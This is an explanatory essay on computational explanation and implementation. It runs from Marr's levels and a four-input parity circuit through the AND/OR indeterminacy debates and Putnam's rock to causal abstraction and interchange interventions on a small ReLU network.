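# What counts as ground truth when a system's wiring is fully known

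## What is known when the wiring is known, and what is still being asked

The wiring of an information-processing system is the complete record of its parts, the connections between them and how each part responds to its inputs. For a computer chip, the record lists the transistors and the lines that join them. For an artificial neural network, it consists of the architecture (how many units there are and which feeds which) and the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on another. Neuroscientists have no such record of a human brain, but engineers often have one for a chip or a network. Those engineers can also run the system as often as they like, read any internal value and change any part.

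Researchers who know a system's full wiring still ask what it computes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) had a record of the chip's 3,510 transistors and a simulation of every wire, but found that the usual methods of neuroscience did not reveal how it processes information. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists who can record neural activity as finely as they wish and intervene on it with unlimited precision, and ask what work would remain before they could explain thought and behaviour. Many authors have held that a great deal would remain. Geiger and colleagues point out that people who study artificial neural networks are already in this position, limited only by the computation their tools require.

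The question matters in practice because people who develop methods for analysing brains or networks want to test them first on systems they already understand. A system whose wiring is fully known can serve this purpose only if the wiring, alone or with something added, is enough to determine what the method should find.

In everyday speech, people use several of the terms interchangeably. A *function* is the pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever happens in between. An *algorithm* is the set of intermediate steps and variables that leads from inputs to outputs. Long division and repeated subtraction, for instance, are two algorithms for the same function. *Implementation* is the relation between a physical system, or a network, and an algorithm it carries out. *Ground truth* is the description of a system against which people judge whether a method's finding is right.

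### Marr's levels

The best-known version of these distinctions comes from the neuroscientist David Marr and his collaborator Tomaso Poggio. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), they argued that the central nervous system must be understood at four "nearly independent" levels: the nature of the computation, the algorithms for it, the mechanisms they rely on, and the hardware. In general, they wrote, the problem determines the computation, the available hardware determines the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the mechanisms.

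A few months later, Marr (1976) filled in the list of levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*. Transistors, diodes, neurons and synapses are at the bottom. Adders, multipliers and memories come next, then the algorithm, then the theory of the computation as a whole. His example was the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Mathematicians can define the transform without saying how to calculate it. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel, optical one.

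In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, Marr (1982) reduced the earlier four levels of analysis to three: computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware implementation. He explained them using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the cash register does, which is add, and why. Marr derived the reason from what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether the customer splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. A purchase followed by a refund should come to zero. Marr called it a mathematical theorem that these conditions define addition, but that is too strong if they are read purely as algebra. Suppose a register cubed the prices, summed the cubes and took the cube root.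 Its totals would not depend on order or grouping either, and refunds would still cancel purchases, but it would charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. The condition about piles rules this register out if taken literally, because a customer who paid for the two items separately would hand over 7, since money adds in the ordinary way.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress the "why" in Marr's computational level, which they think most commentators have neglected, and tie it to the environment in which a system works. This limits what complete wiring can explain, since a list of a cash register's transistors, for example, doesn't include shoppers' expectations about how their bill is totaled.

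The algorithmic level covers the choice of representation and the choice of procedure. Thirty-seven can be represented as 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals. The representation affects which operations are easy. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is hard in Roman numerals. The usual procedure for addition with Arabic numerals is to add the rightmost digits first and carry. The hardware level concerns what physically carries out the procedure. A child who adds on paper may be using the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Marr also mentioned a machine that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to run a standard algorithm that never loses at tic-tac-toe.

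Marr (1982), in *Vision*, described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". An algorithm has to suit both its task and its machine, but there is a wide choice at each level, and some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them. The afterimage of a light bulb is mainly a matter of physical mechanism. An explanation of the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two appearances in depth, has to mention the two interpretations. Later in the book, when an imaginary objector asks whether the levels are really independent, Marr replies "Not really". The computational theory is fairly independent of the other levels because only the task determines it, but the algorithm depends heavily on both the theory and the hardware. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, argued that the connections between levels now deserve the emphasis. He added learning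 and evolution to the list of levels and conceded that any attempt at a complete list is arbitrary.

Most of Marr's examples of the loose connection between levels run downwards, from what a device computes to how it is built. Knowing that a device adds is not enough to tell someone how it adds, and knowing that it carries digits is not enough to tell them whether it uses gears or transistors. An analyst with the complete wiring starts from the hardware and has to find the upper levels. Marr claimed less about that direction. He thought that a person who probed single elements of a conventional computer would be unlikely to discern what any of them was doing, and he saw no point in trying to understand the fast Fourier transform through the transistors of an IBM 370, a mainframe of the period, because "it's too difficult". This claim about effort leaves open whether a sufficiently patient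 analyst would find one algorithm or several that fit equally well, a problem that arises even in a machine far smaller than an IBM 370.

### A circuit with four inputs

Geiger and colleagues use a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1, and three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs match and 0 if they differ. The first gate compares inputs 1 and 2, the second compares inputs 3 and 4, and the third compares the outputs of the first two.

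The circuit solves a small version of a task that psychologists have long given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within one pair, same or different, matches the relation within the other. The answer is yes for a pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces, and also for two pairs that each contain different objects. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have not been shown to.

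There are sixteen possible inputs:

| Number of ones | Inputs 1 to 4 | Do 1 and 2 match? | Do 3 and 4 match? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1000, 0100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0010, 0001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1100, 0011 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1110, 1101 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1011, 0111 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 exactly when the number of ones is even. A pair matches when it holds no ones or two, and differs when it holds a single one. The two comparisons therefore agree when both pairs hold an even number of ones or both hold an odd number, and either way the total is even. The same thing follows from arithmetic modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 = 0. Each gate turns its inputs x and y into 1 + x + y, so the output is

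1 + (1 + a₁ + a₂) + (1 + a₃ + a₄) = 1 + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄,

which is 1 when the inputs sum to an even number. Engineers know this function as even parity, and they use it to detect a single flipped bit in stored or transmitted data.

The same function therefore has two natural descriptions, "same relation?" and "even count?". In Marr's terms, they share the *what* but differ in the *why*, since a comparative psychologist and a designer of memory chips would want the circuit for different reasons. The descriptions coincide only because there are four inputs with two values each. They extend to different cases, though the circuit implements neither extension. "Even count?" extends to five inputs, where there are no longer two pairs to compare, and "same relation?" extends to objects of many kinds, where a count of ones means nothing.

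The function also has several algorithms. Because the order of terms in the sum makes no difference, a circuit could just as well compare input 1 with 3 and input 2 with 4, or 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. (With richer objects it could not. For a diamond, a circle and two squares, the original pairing gives a no, and comparing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives a yes.) A running scan would go through the inputs in order and keep a note of whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A count would add up the ones and then check whether the total is even. All five give the output 1 on the inputs 1100 and 1010, but they get there through different intermediate values:

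| Algorithm | Intermediate values on 1100 | Intermediate values on 1010 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Compare 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Compare 1 with 4, and 2 with 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Running scan | odd, even, even, even | odd, odd, even, even |
| Count | 2 | 2 |

cybertronai's *N-bit parity*, an online summary of a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, describes a network that learns parity from examples and develops internal units that respond to the number of ones in the input. In the ideal form, one unit switches on when at least one input is on, the next when at least two are, and so on. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts their values. With four inputs, the result is 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one, so reversing it gives the function in the table.

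### Predicting, describing and judging

Anyone with a complete record of a system's wiring can simulate it to predict its output for any input, or to find out what would happen if a wire broke. To allow this, the record has to include how each part responds. Jonas and Kording point out that even a perfect map of a brain's neurons and connections would lack the input-output behaviour of each neuron. Each simulation run, however, covers only one case. Sixteen runs cover every input to the four-input circuit, but a circuit with 64 inputs has about 18 billion billion input patterns, and the wiring record does not include a summary of how the circuit responds to them.

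It is harder to say what the system computes, even with a complete table. The sixteen rows cannot distinguish the five algorithms. The wiring can help, because the three-gate circuit has a line that carries the result of comparing inputs 1 and 2 but none for comparing 1 and 3. But Geiger and colleagues also describe a rival circuit for the same function, in which one part compares inputs 1 and 2 and another computes the final answer from all four inputs and passes it to the output. No part of this circuit represents whether inputs 3 and 4 match. Yet the values of its two internal parts agree exactly when inputs 3 and 4 do, so anyone who looks at both can recover the missing comparison. Geiger and colleagues ask whether this circuit carries out the algorithm of the two comparisons, and their answer depends on how freely an analyst may redescribe the parts, which the wiring does not settle.

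A further question is which method of analysis got the system right. Suppose one method returns "it checks parity", another "it compares two pairs", and a third a list of the parts whose removal changes the output. All three findings may be true of the circuit. To count one as correct and another as a failure, researchers have to choose one description as the ground truth, called the *reference description*, and say how closely a finding must match it. Jonas and Kording could judge the methods they tried because they already had the description that computer science students learn, in terms of registers, adders and gates. It came from computer architecture, and the list of transistors alone would not have supplied it. Researchers who chose "parity" as the reference description for the four-input circuit would mark "same relation" wrong, though the two agree on every row of the table.

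## Assigning symbols to physical states

The table for the four-input circuit uses 0s and 1s, but a physical circuit has only voltages, so someone has to decide which voltages count as 0 and which as 1. The function the circuit computes depends on that decision. A complete record of the wiring gives the voltage on every line for every input, but it does not include the decision.

### Swapping the labels

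Consider a gate whose output is high when both of its inputs are high, and low otherwise:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | High = 1, low = 0 | High = 0, low = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

A circuit that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high counts as 1, because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. The same voltages make it an OR gate if low counts as 1, because it then gives 1 when at least one input is 1.

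The same swap changes what the circuit of three XNOR gates computes. With the labels exchanged, each gate gives 1 when its inputs differ, and the whole circuit gives 1 for an odd number of ones instead of an even number. Two analysts could measure identical voltages, and one could report "even parity" while the other reports "odd parity".

The freedom to choose labels has limits. An analyst can label the gate's three lines in eight ways, which produce eight different functions. None of them is XOR, which gives 1 only when the inputs differ. The gate produces one output voltage in three of the four cases and the other in only one, whereas XOR needs two cases of each.

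### A device with three voltage ranges

Engineers could remove this ambiguity by agreeing that the higher voltage always means 1. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) describes a device that would remain ambiguous even with this agreement. It has three voltage ranges: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

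| Input voltages, in either order | Output voltage | Only high counts as 1 | Only low counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, medium | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, low | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is AND and the fourth is OR. High counts as 1 and low as 0 in both, so they differ only in the symbol assigned to medium. Exchanging symbols cannot turn one column into the other, because the entry 0, 0 → 0 in the AND column could come from two medium inputs or two low ones, and these have different entries in the OR column.

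Three ranges can be sorted into two groups in three ways, and the wiring rules out one of them. Suppose low and high both count as 0 and medium counts as 1. Two low inputs then give 0, but a low and a high input give 1. The inputs are 0, 0 in both cases, so this grouping does not define a function. The other two groupings each give a consistent function, and the voltages provide no reason to prefer either.

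Shagrir pairs this device with another, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the second device is an XOR gate. If only low counts as 0, it is an OR gate. An AND gate and an XOR gate that share their inputs can add two binary digits, because XOR gives the units and AND gives the carry. For example, they turn 1 and 1 into 10, which is binary for two. The same pair of devices is an adder under the first grouping and a pair of OR gates under the second, which would turn 1 and 1 into 11. Shagrir argues that people could build a system with two such readings for an automaton with any number of gates, though it might be very costly, but he does not claim that every physical system is like this.

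### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to its surroundings, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton has a limited list of states and a rule for which state follows which. John Searle wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program. Both were attacking the idea that to have a mind is to carry out the right computation. If a rock carries out every computation, that idea implies that a rock has a mind.

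Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument in detail. Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, so that in seven steps it goes through ABABABA. The construction runs as follows:

1. Choose an object, such as a rock, and a period, such as 12:00 to 12:07.
2. Assume that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Putnam's reason is that electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks keep reaching it.
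3. Divide the period into seven minutes. Collect all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute into a group called s₁, those of the second minute into s₂, and so on. Because the rock never repeats a state, no state belongs to two groups.
4. Define a physical state *a* as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and a physical state *b* as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
5. Let *a* stand for A and *b* for B. The rock has now gone through ABABABA.

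Nothing in this depends on the automaton. A different sorting of the same seven groups gives one that cycles through three states:

| Group of physical states | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state cycle | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

Putnam added that *a* really causes *b*. A being with unlimited mathematical ability who knew the laws of nature, the state of the rock and the conditions at its boundary could work out that *b* would follow.

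Searle gave less detail. He asserted that some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as WordStar, and that a big enough wall would implement any program. According to Shagrir, Jack Copeland supplied a proof in 1996. The proof covers any object with enough distinguishable parts, provided that the program's storage locations may be in different parts of the object at different times. Copeland did not welcome the result and blamed the notion of implementation behind it. On that notion, which Putnam and Searle share, a system implements an automaton if someone can map its physical states onto the automaton's states so that the sequences match.

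### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers argues that a matching sequence is not enough for implementation. An automaton's rules cover what would happen from each of its states, so a system implements the automaton only if the corresponding physical changes would occur whenever the system was in the corresponding state. Putnam's rock fails this test even for the changes that took place, because with slightly different surroundings at 12:03 it might have gone into a state outside all seven groups. Putnam's mathematical being could predict *b* only by also using the conditions during the following minute, which Chalmers considers illegitimate.

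Putnam's construction reproduces only a trace, the list of states that an automaton visits on one run. Nothing in the rock corresponds to the parts of the automaton that the run leaves out. If the automaton's rules include a step from C to D, the rock must have a physical state for C that would lead to the state for D, even if the run never reaches C.

But Chalmers found that an ordinary object can easily meet these requirements. Suppose it contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it. The dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it, such as a set of marks on a rock. With the dial at 1, the clock states stand for the states of the automaton's actual run. With the dial at 2, they stand for a run that starts from a state the first run missed. Further dial settings can be added until every state has a counterpart,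 and all the transitions are then reliable. Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind, since each can only follow fixed sequences.

Putnam conceded that his result does not extend to automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock does not give the right outputs. He argued instead that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. This claim holds if the system also has a dial and a complete memory of its past inputs. A clock cannot replace the memory, because it runs on regardless of the input. Chalmers compared a machine that outputs 0 whatever it receives with one that runs a long calculation to test whether its input is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If the simple machine is given a dial and an input memory, it also implements the prime-testing automaton. Each possible input history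 leaves the memory in a different state, so an analyst can let each memory state stand for the stage the prime test would have reached. Chalmers called this "quite counterintuitive" but accepted it for automata of this type.

His solution was the *combinatorial state automaton*, whose state is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each with its own range of values. A rule for each component determines its next value from the inputs and the current values of the components. A system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate physical region and every combination of values would change as the rules specify. If the regions could overlap freely, an analyst could define each component through an arbitrary mapping of the whole system, and the conditions would be no stricter than before.

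Input memories no longer help. Suppose a system has three parts and each keeps its own record of the inputs. The first part's next state then depends only on its current state and the input, but the automaton's rules will almost certainly make the first component depend on the others too. An analyst can make the mapping work only if every part records the states of all three. Each record then triples in length at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length.

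Chalmers admitted that such a system would satisfy his definition if it could exist, and thought the definition needed a further condition to exclude it. He also worried that requiring separate regions might be too strict. A computer with virtual memory stores the same item in different places at different times, so the item has no region of its own. His later account of computation, which circulated from 1994 and appeared in print in 2011, developed from this reply.

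Chalmers's combinatorial automata rule out Putnam's rock and, almost certainly, Searle's wall. Bishop (2002) replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* with the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. But a trace is not enough to identify what a system computes, because an AND gate and an OR gate leave the same trace when both inputs to each gate are 1.

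The gate examples survive because they meet all of Chalmers's conditions. The three-range device would respond in the same way on any occasion, and its table covers every combination of inputs. Its inputs and output are separate lines. Each group consists of neighbouring voltages, unlike the scattered states that Putnam collected under *a*. All this is true of the AND reading and of the OR reading. Chalmers himself expected most systems to implement more than one automaton. He thought that observers may choose which description to use, but that whether a given description fits is an objective matter. Someone with the complete wiring can therefore reject the claim that a wall runs WordStar but still has no basis for choosing between AND and OR. (For neural networks, Geiger and colleagues discuss a recent theorem that revives a version of Putnam's worry if analysts may use any mapping they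 like.)

### Choosing between AND and OR

Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent determines which gate the device is. He argues that some systems implement several automata at once, and that people classify such a system by different automata in different settings. The system's own physical properties support all these readings equally, so he concludes that the content of its states, meaning what they stand for, must select the relevant one. If low and medium stand for apples and high for oranges, the three-range device is an AND gate. If low stands for apples and both medium and high for oranges, it is an OR gate. Only the pattern of sameness and difference matters, so replacing apples and oranges with green and red would change nothing. Mark Sprevak and Michael Rescorla have made versions of the same argument.

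*Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, a post on the Brains Blog, disputes the last step. It discusses Shagrir's example of a device that controls an arm with two pressure sensors. In one set-up, pressure on a sensor produces a high voltage, and the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. In the other, pressure produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only if both are pressed. This is the label swap in a working machine, and Shagrir calls the device an OR gate in the first set-up and an AND gate in the second because of what the voltages represent. According to the post, ordinary causal facts about which voltages the sensors send and how the device responds to them are enough. Representation is only a "gloss" on those facts, and it determines nothing further once the response to every voltage is specified.

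This explains convincingly why the arm moves, but less convincingly what the device computes. The device responds to each voltage in the same way in both set-ups. If that response fixes the computation, the device computes the same thing in both, and the description of what it computes includes neither AND nor OR. If the device is OR in one and AND in the other, the difference lies outside the device, in whether pressure raises or lowers the voltage. Even that fact doesn't settle which gate the device is, because someone who counted "not pressed" and "not moving" as 1 would call it an AND gate in the first set-up, where the arm stays still only if neither sensor is pressed.

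The semantic view is harder to apply to a system's internal states than to its inputs and outputs. Shagrir allows that two automata may match on all inputs and outputs, in which case they must be distinguished by the content of their internal states. But Geiger and colleagues assign content to internal states largely by their causal role in an algorithm. In the circuit that compares two pairs, the output of the second gate represents "these two are the same" because of its place between the inputs and the final comparison. If content is assigned this way, an analyst has to know the algorithm first and cannot use content to find it. Gualtiero Piccinini, who defends a mechanistic account of computation, similarly objected that theories that explain mental content by computation become circular if content also determines what is being computed. Shagrir answers that such theories must explain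 the content of computational states in some independent, non-semantic way. Geiger and colleagues agree that an independent account of content might narrow the choice, but they do not supply one.

#### Function and mechanism

Piccinini accepts most of Shagrir's argument. According to Shagrir, Piccinini agrees that something outside the device determines which automaton it implements, but thinks the device's function within a larger mechanism can do this without appeal to content. Suppose the three-range device drives a motor that runs only on a high voltage. Low and medium voltages then have the same effect, and the device works as an AND gate. If the motor also runs on a medium voltage, the device works as an OR gate.

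A motor with three settings is a problem for this view. If it stands still on low, turns slowly on medium and turns fast on high, the surrounding mechanism responds differently to all three ranges and gives no reason to prefer either grouping. Piccinini can appeal to the mechanism's purpose, since on his account an artefact's function depends on how it contributes to the goals of its designers or users. If the users only care whether the motor is running, the device is an OR gate. The answer then depends on people's goals, but not necessarily on the analyst's. Dimitri Coelho Mollo, another defender of the mechanistic approach, argues that a laptop's functions depend on its designers and users but are still objective, because an outside observer has to accept them as they are. Even if these functions are objective, the wiring alone does not determine them.

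Joe Dewhurst (2018) denies that anyone has to choose between AND and OR. In Shagrir's account of his view, the device's computational identity is the voltage table itself, with three types of digit and a fixed way of processing them. AND and OR are further descriptions that, unlike the table, depend on representation. The difficulty is that a copy of the device running at half the voltage would have a different table and so compute something else. Dewhurst conceded that his view, taken to the extreme, might mean that no two systems ever compute the same thing, and called this "a serious issue". He suggested that experts could say which physical properties are relevant, much as a physicist can treat a wooden bar and a metal bar as equivalent if only their temperature matters.

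Shagrir replies that a bar has many physical properties for the physicist to choose from. If the voltage table is the device's only computational property, the experts have nothing to choose from. If AND and OR are computational properties too, the experts are selecting one of several automata, as Shagrir said people do.

Coelho Mollo (2018) solves the problem of the half-voltage copy by replacing the voltages with classes. High, medium and low become A, B and C, and any device with the same pattern of As, Bs and Cs performs the same computation. So an ordinary two-state AND gate and the three-range device never perform the same computation, even when both serve as AND gates. Coelho Mollo accepts this because the three-range device is more versatile. Shagrir objects that people don't classify machines this way. If a factory made a batch of sensors that all relied on one automaton, he argues,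 and someone later discovered that a few of them also implemented another, nobody would conclude that those few had been performing a different computation. He adds that scientists explain the addition of two digits by citing an AND gate and an XOR gate, whatever else the parts could do.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "computational". Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo both allow that the two devices may share a logical function, and Shagrir allows that they differ in the full set of automata they implement. Coelho Mollo's table has a practical advantage, because someone who starts from the wiring can work it out without asking what the device is for. They still have to decide how finely to sort the voltages. If the device turned out to respond differently to 0–1 volts than to 1.5–3 volts, the table would need a fourth letter.

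#### Living with the indeterminacy

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, conclude that a physical system's dynamics do not determine which function it computes, except in special cases. The indeterminacy remains in larger systems. Shagrir cites their proof that when five or more of these double-reading gates are combined, there is almost no chance that the two overall functions will be logically equivalent. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir (2021), in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, argue that the term "computational indeterminacy" covers two different things. The gate examples suggest why a distinction is useful. Swapping labels changes only the symbols that stand for two agreed groups of voltages, while the three-range device leaves open how to group the voltages.

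One objection is that computation would then explain very little. People say that a calculator adds because it contains an AND gate and an XOR gate, but this explanation seems to fail if it is equally true that the calculator contains two OR gates. One reply is that the explanation depends only on the grouping that matters for addition. The calculator's user reads the outputs under that grouping, and it is a fact about the circuit that outputs read this way are correct sums. The OR reading would matter to someone who used the same circuit for something else. Fresco and colleagues see this as a real possibility in biology, where a single neural structure may perform several cognitive functions, each supported by a different computation. They therefore advise neuroscientists to be cautious about proposing a single function for a neural system.

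Geiger and colleagues are also willing to accept a permissive definition of implementation, but they set a stricter standard for explanation. A good description of a system should predict what it will do in cases nobody has observed yet. This standard helps to choose between descriptions that make different predictions, but not when an AND gate becomes an OR gate under a change of labels, because both descriptions predict the same voltages. Researchers who use such a gate to test a method of analysis have to specify the encoding as well as the function. Otherwise, if their reference description is AND and the method returns OR, they cannot tell whether the method is wrong or used the opposite labels.

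## Grouping parts into variables: the theory of causal abstraction

After deciding which voltages count as 0 and which as 1, an analyst must still decide which groups of a system's parts stand for which variables in a proposed algorithm. A neural network may have thousands of units for every variable, and no single unit has to correspond to one. The theory of causal abstraction provides a test for such groupings. The analyst changes a group of units, makes the matching change in the algorithm, and checks whether the two still agree. Like Chalmers's account of implementation, the test covers what the system would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does.

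### Causal models and interventions

The theory describes both the system and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from other variables. For the circuit with four inputs, Geiger, Harding and Icard call the inputs A₁ to A₄, the two comparisons B₁ and B₂, and the output C. The rules are B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂), B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄) and C = XNOR(B₁, B₂). Running the model means setting the inputs and applying the rules in order.

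An intervention replaces one or more rules and leaves the others unchanged. The simplest kind, a hard intervention, replaces a rule with a constant. On the input 1110, for example, B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0. Forcing B₂ to 1 cuts its connection to inputs 3 and 4, and C becomes 1. Other interventions give a variable a new rule that still depends on other variables. An analyst could turn the B₂ gate into an AND gate, or make it depend on all four inputs.

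*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) allows almost any operation on a model's rules but singles out families of operations that behave like hard interventions. In these families, two operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second operation on the same variable must override the first. Flipping a variable's value fails the second condition, because a second flip restores the original value. Fixing one decimal digit of a number meets both conditions, so an analyst may treat each digit as a separate variable even if the system stores only the whole number.

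### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Suppose L is a detailed model of a system and H is a simpler model of an algorithm. To compare them, an analyst needs two maps. One, τ, turns a complete state of L into a complete state of H. The other, ω, turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. H is an *exact transformation* of L if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

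τ(Run(L after *i*)) = Run(H after ω(*i*)).

On the left, the analyst intervenes on the detailed model, runs it and translates the result. On the right, the analyst translates the intervention first and then runs the simple model. Both procedures must produce the same state. Every state of H must also correspond to some state of L, and if one intervention on L includes everything another does, the same must hold for their counterparts on H. Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in 2017 for hard interventions, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the definition to the wider families. In one of their examples, L describes bits in a computer's memory and H describes the assembly code that the hardware runs.

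Under this definition, τ can calculate a variable of H from any combination of variables in L. *Constructive abstraction*, which Beckers and Halpern defined in 2019, is stricter. Each variable of H must have its own group of variables in L, with no overlap between groups, and a rule that turns the group's values into a value of that variable. An analyst chooses the groups and rules, which together form an alignment map and determine τ and ω.

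Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that every such map combines three operations: dropping some variables, merging the rest into groups, and merging values within each group. An analyst merged values when counting two of the three voltage ranges, low and medium, as 0.

### The circuit inside a neural network

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a small neural network that implements the four-input circuit. It has four inputs, two rows of four hidden units, and one output. Every unit after the inputs applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Written out from the weights, the first row is

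- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The second row is

- k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

and the output is y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, which counts as 1 if the two units are equal. It assigns h₃ and h₄ to B₂ in the same way. The output C counts as 1 if y is 0. The second row has no counterpart in the circuit.

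On the input 1110, the first pair matches, so h₁ and h₂ are both 0. The second pair differs, so h₃ is 1 and h₄ is 0. The second row is then 0, 1, 0, 1, so y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Since y is above 0, the answer is no, as it is in the circuit.

Any method that looked only at inputs and outputs would stop there. An *interchange intervention* goes further by mixing two runs. The analyst takes a base input and a source input, and sets part of the system during the base run to the values it had during the source run. Here the base is 1110, the source is 1000, and the analyst transfers h₁ and h₂:

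| | Base: 1110 | Source: 1000 | Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂ | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| h₃, h₄ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Sum before the last ReLU | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.98 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C, read from the network | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B₁, B₂ in the circuit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| C in the circuit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

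The network and the circuit agree after the change. Both ordinary runs give a no, so the yes in the last column cannot have been copied from the source. The network produces it by combining "the first pair differs" from one run with "the second pair differs" from the other, as the algorithm requires.

There are 256 combinations of base and source for each comparison, and 4,096 if each comparison has its own source. Nobody has to run them all, because the output depends only on h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and each of these sums is always 0 or 1. The table covers three of the four possible combinations of these sums. In the fourth, both pairs match, every hidden unit is 0 and the answer is yes. The network therefore implements the circuit under this alignment map.

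The last two weights must be negative. If they were +0.99, y would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly output no on 1010, 1001, 0110 and 0101. The larger network that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built for the same task also subtracts these two terms.

The last two weights could be zero if the inputs were only 0s and 1s, but they matter for other numbers. On 0, 1, 0, 3, both pairs differ, but by different amounts, so k₂ is 2. Without k₃ and k₄, the answer would be no. With them, the sum is 2 − 3.96, so y is 0 and the answer is yes. These weights also affect how the function should be described. "Same relation?" and "even count?" fit equally well on 0s and 1s, but the network still compares relations on other numbers.

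### Which interventions count

The alignment map does not cover the case where h₁ and h₂ both equal 1, which no input produces but an analyst could force. The two units would then be equal, which suggests that the first pair matches. But on the base input 0000, y becomes 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network outputs no, while the circuit with B₁ set to 1 outputs yes.

Changing the rule for B₁ cannot solve this problem completely. The units can take any real value, so suppose an analyst forces h₁ and h₃ to various values and holds h₂ and h₄ at 0:

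| h₁ | h₃ | Network's answer | What B₁ and B₂ would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | Yes | Equal |
| 0.07 | 0.07 | Yes | Equal |
| 0.07 | 0.001 | Yes | Equal |
| 1 | 0.001 | No | Different |

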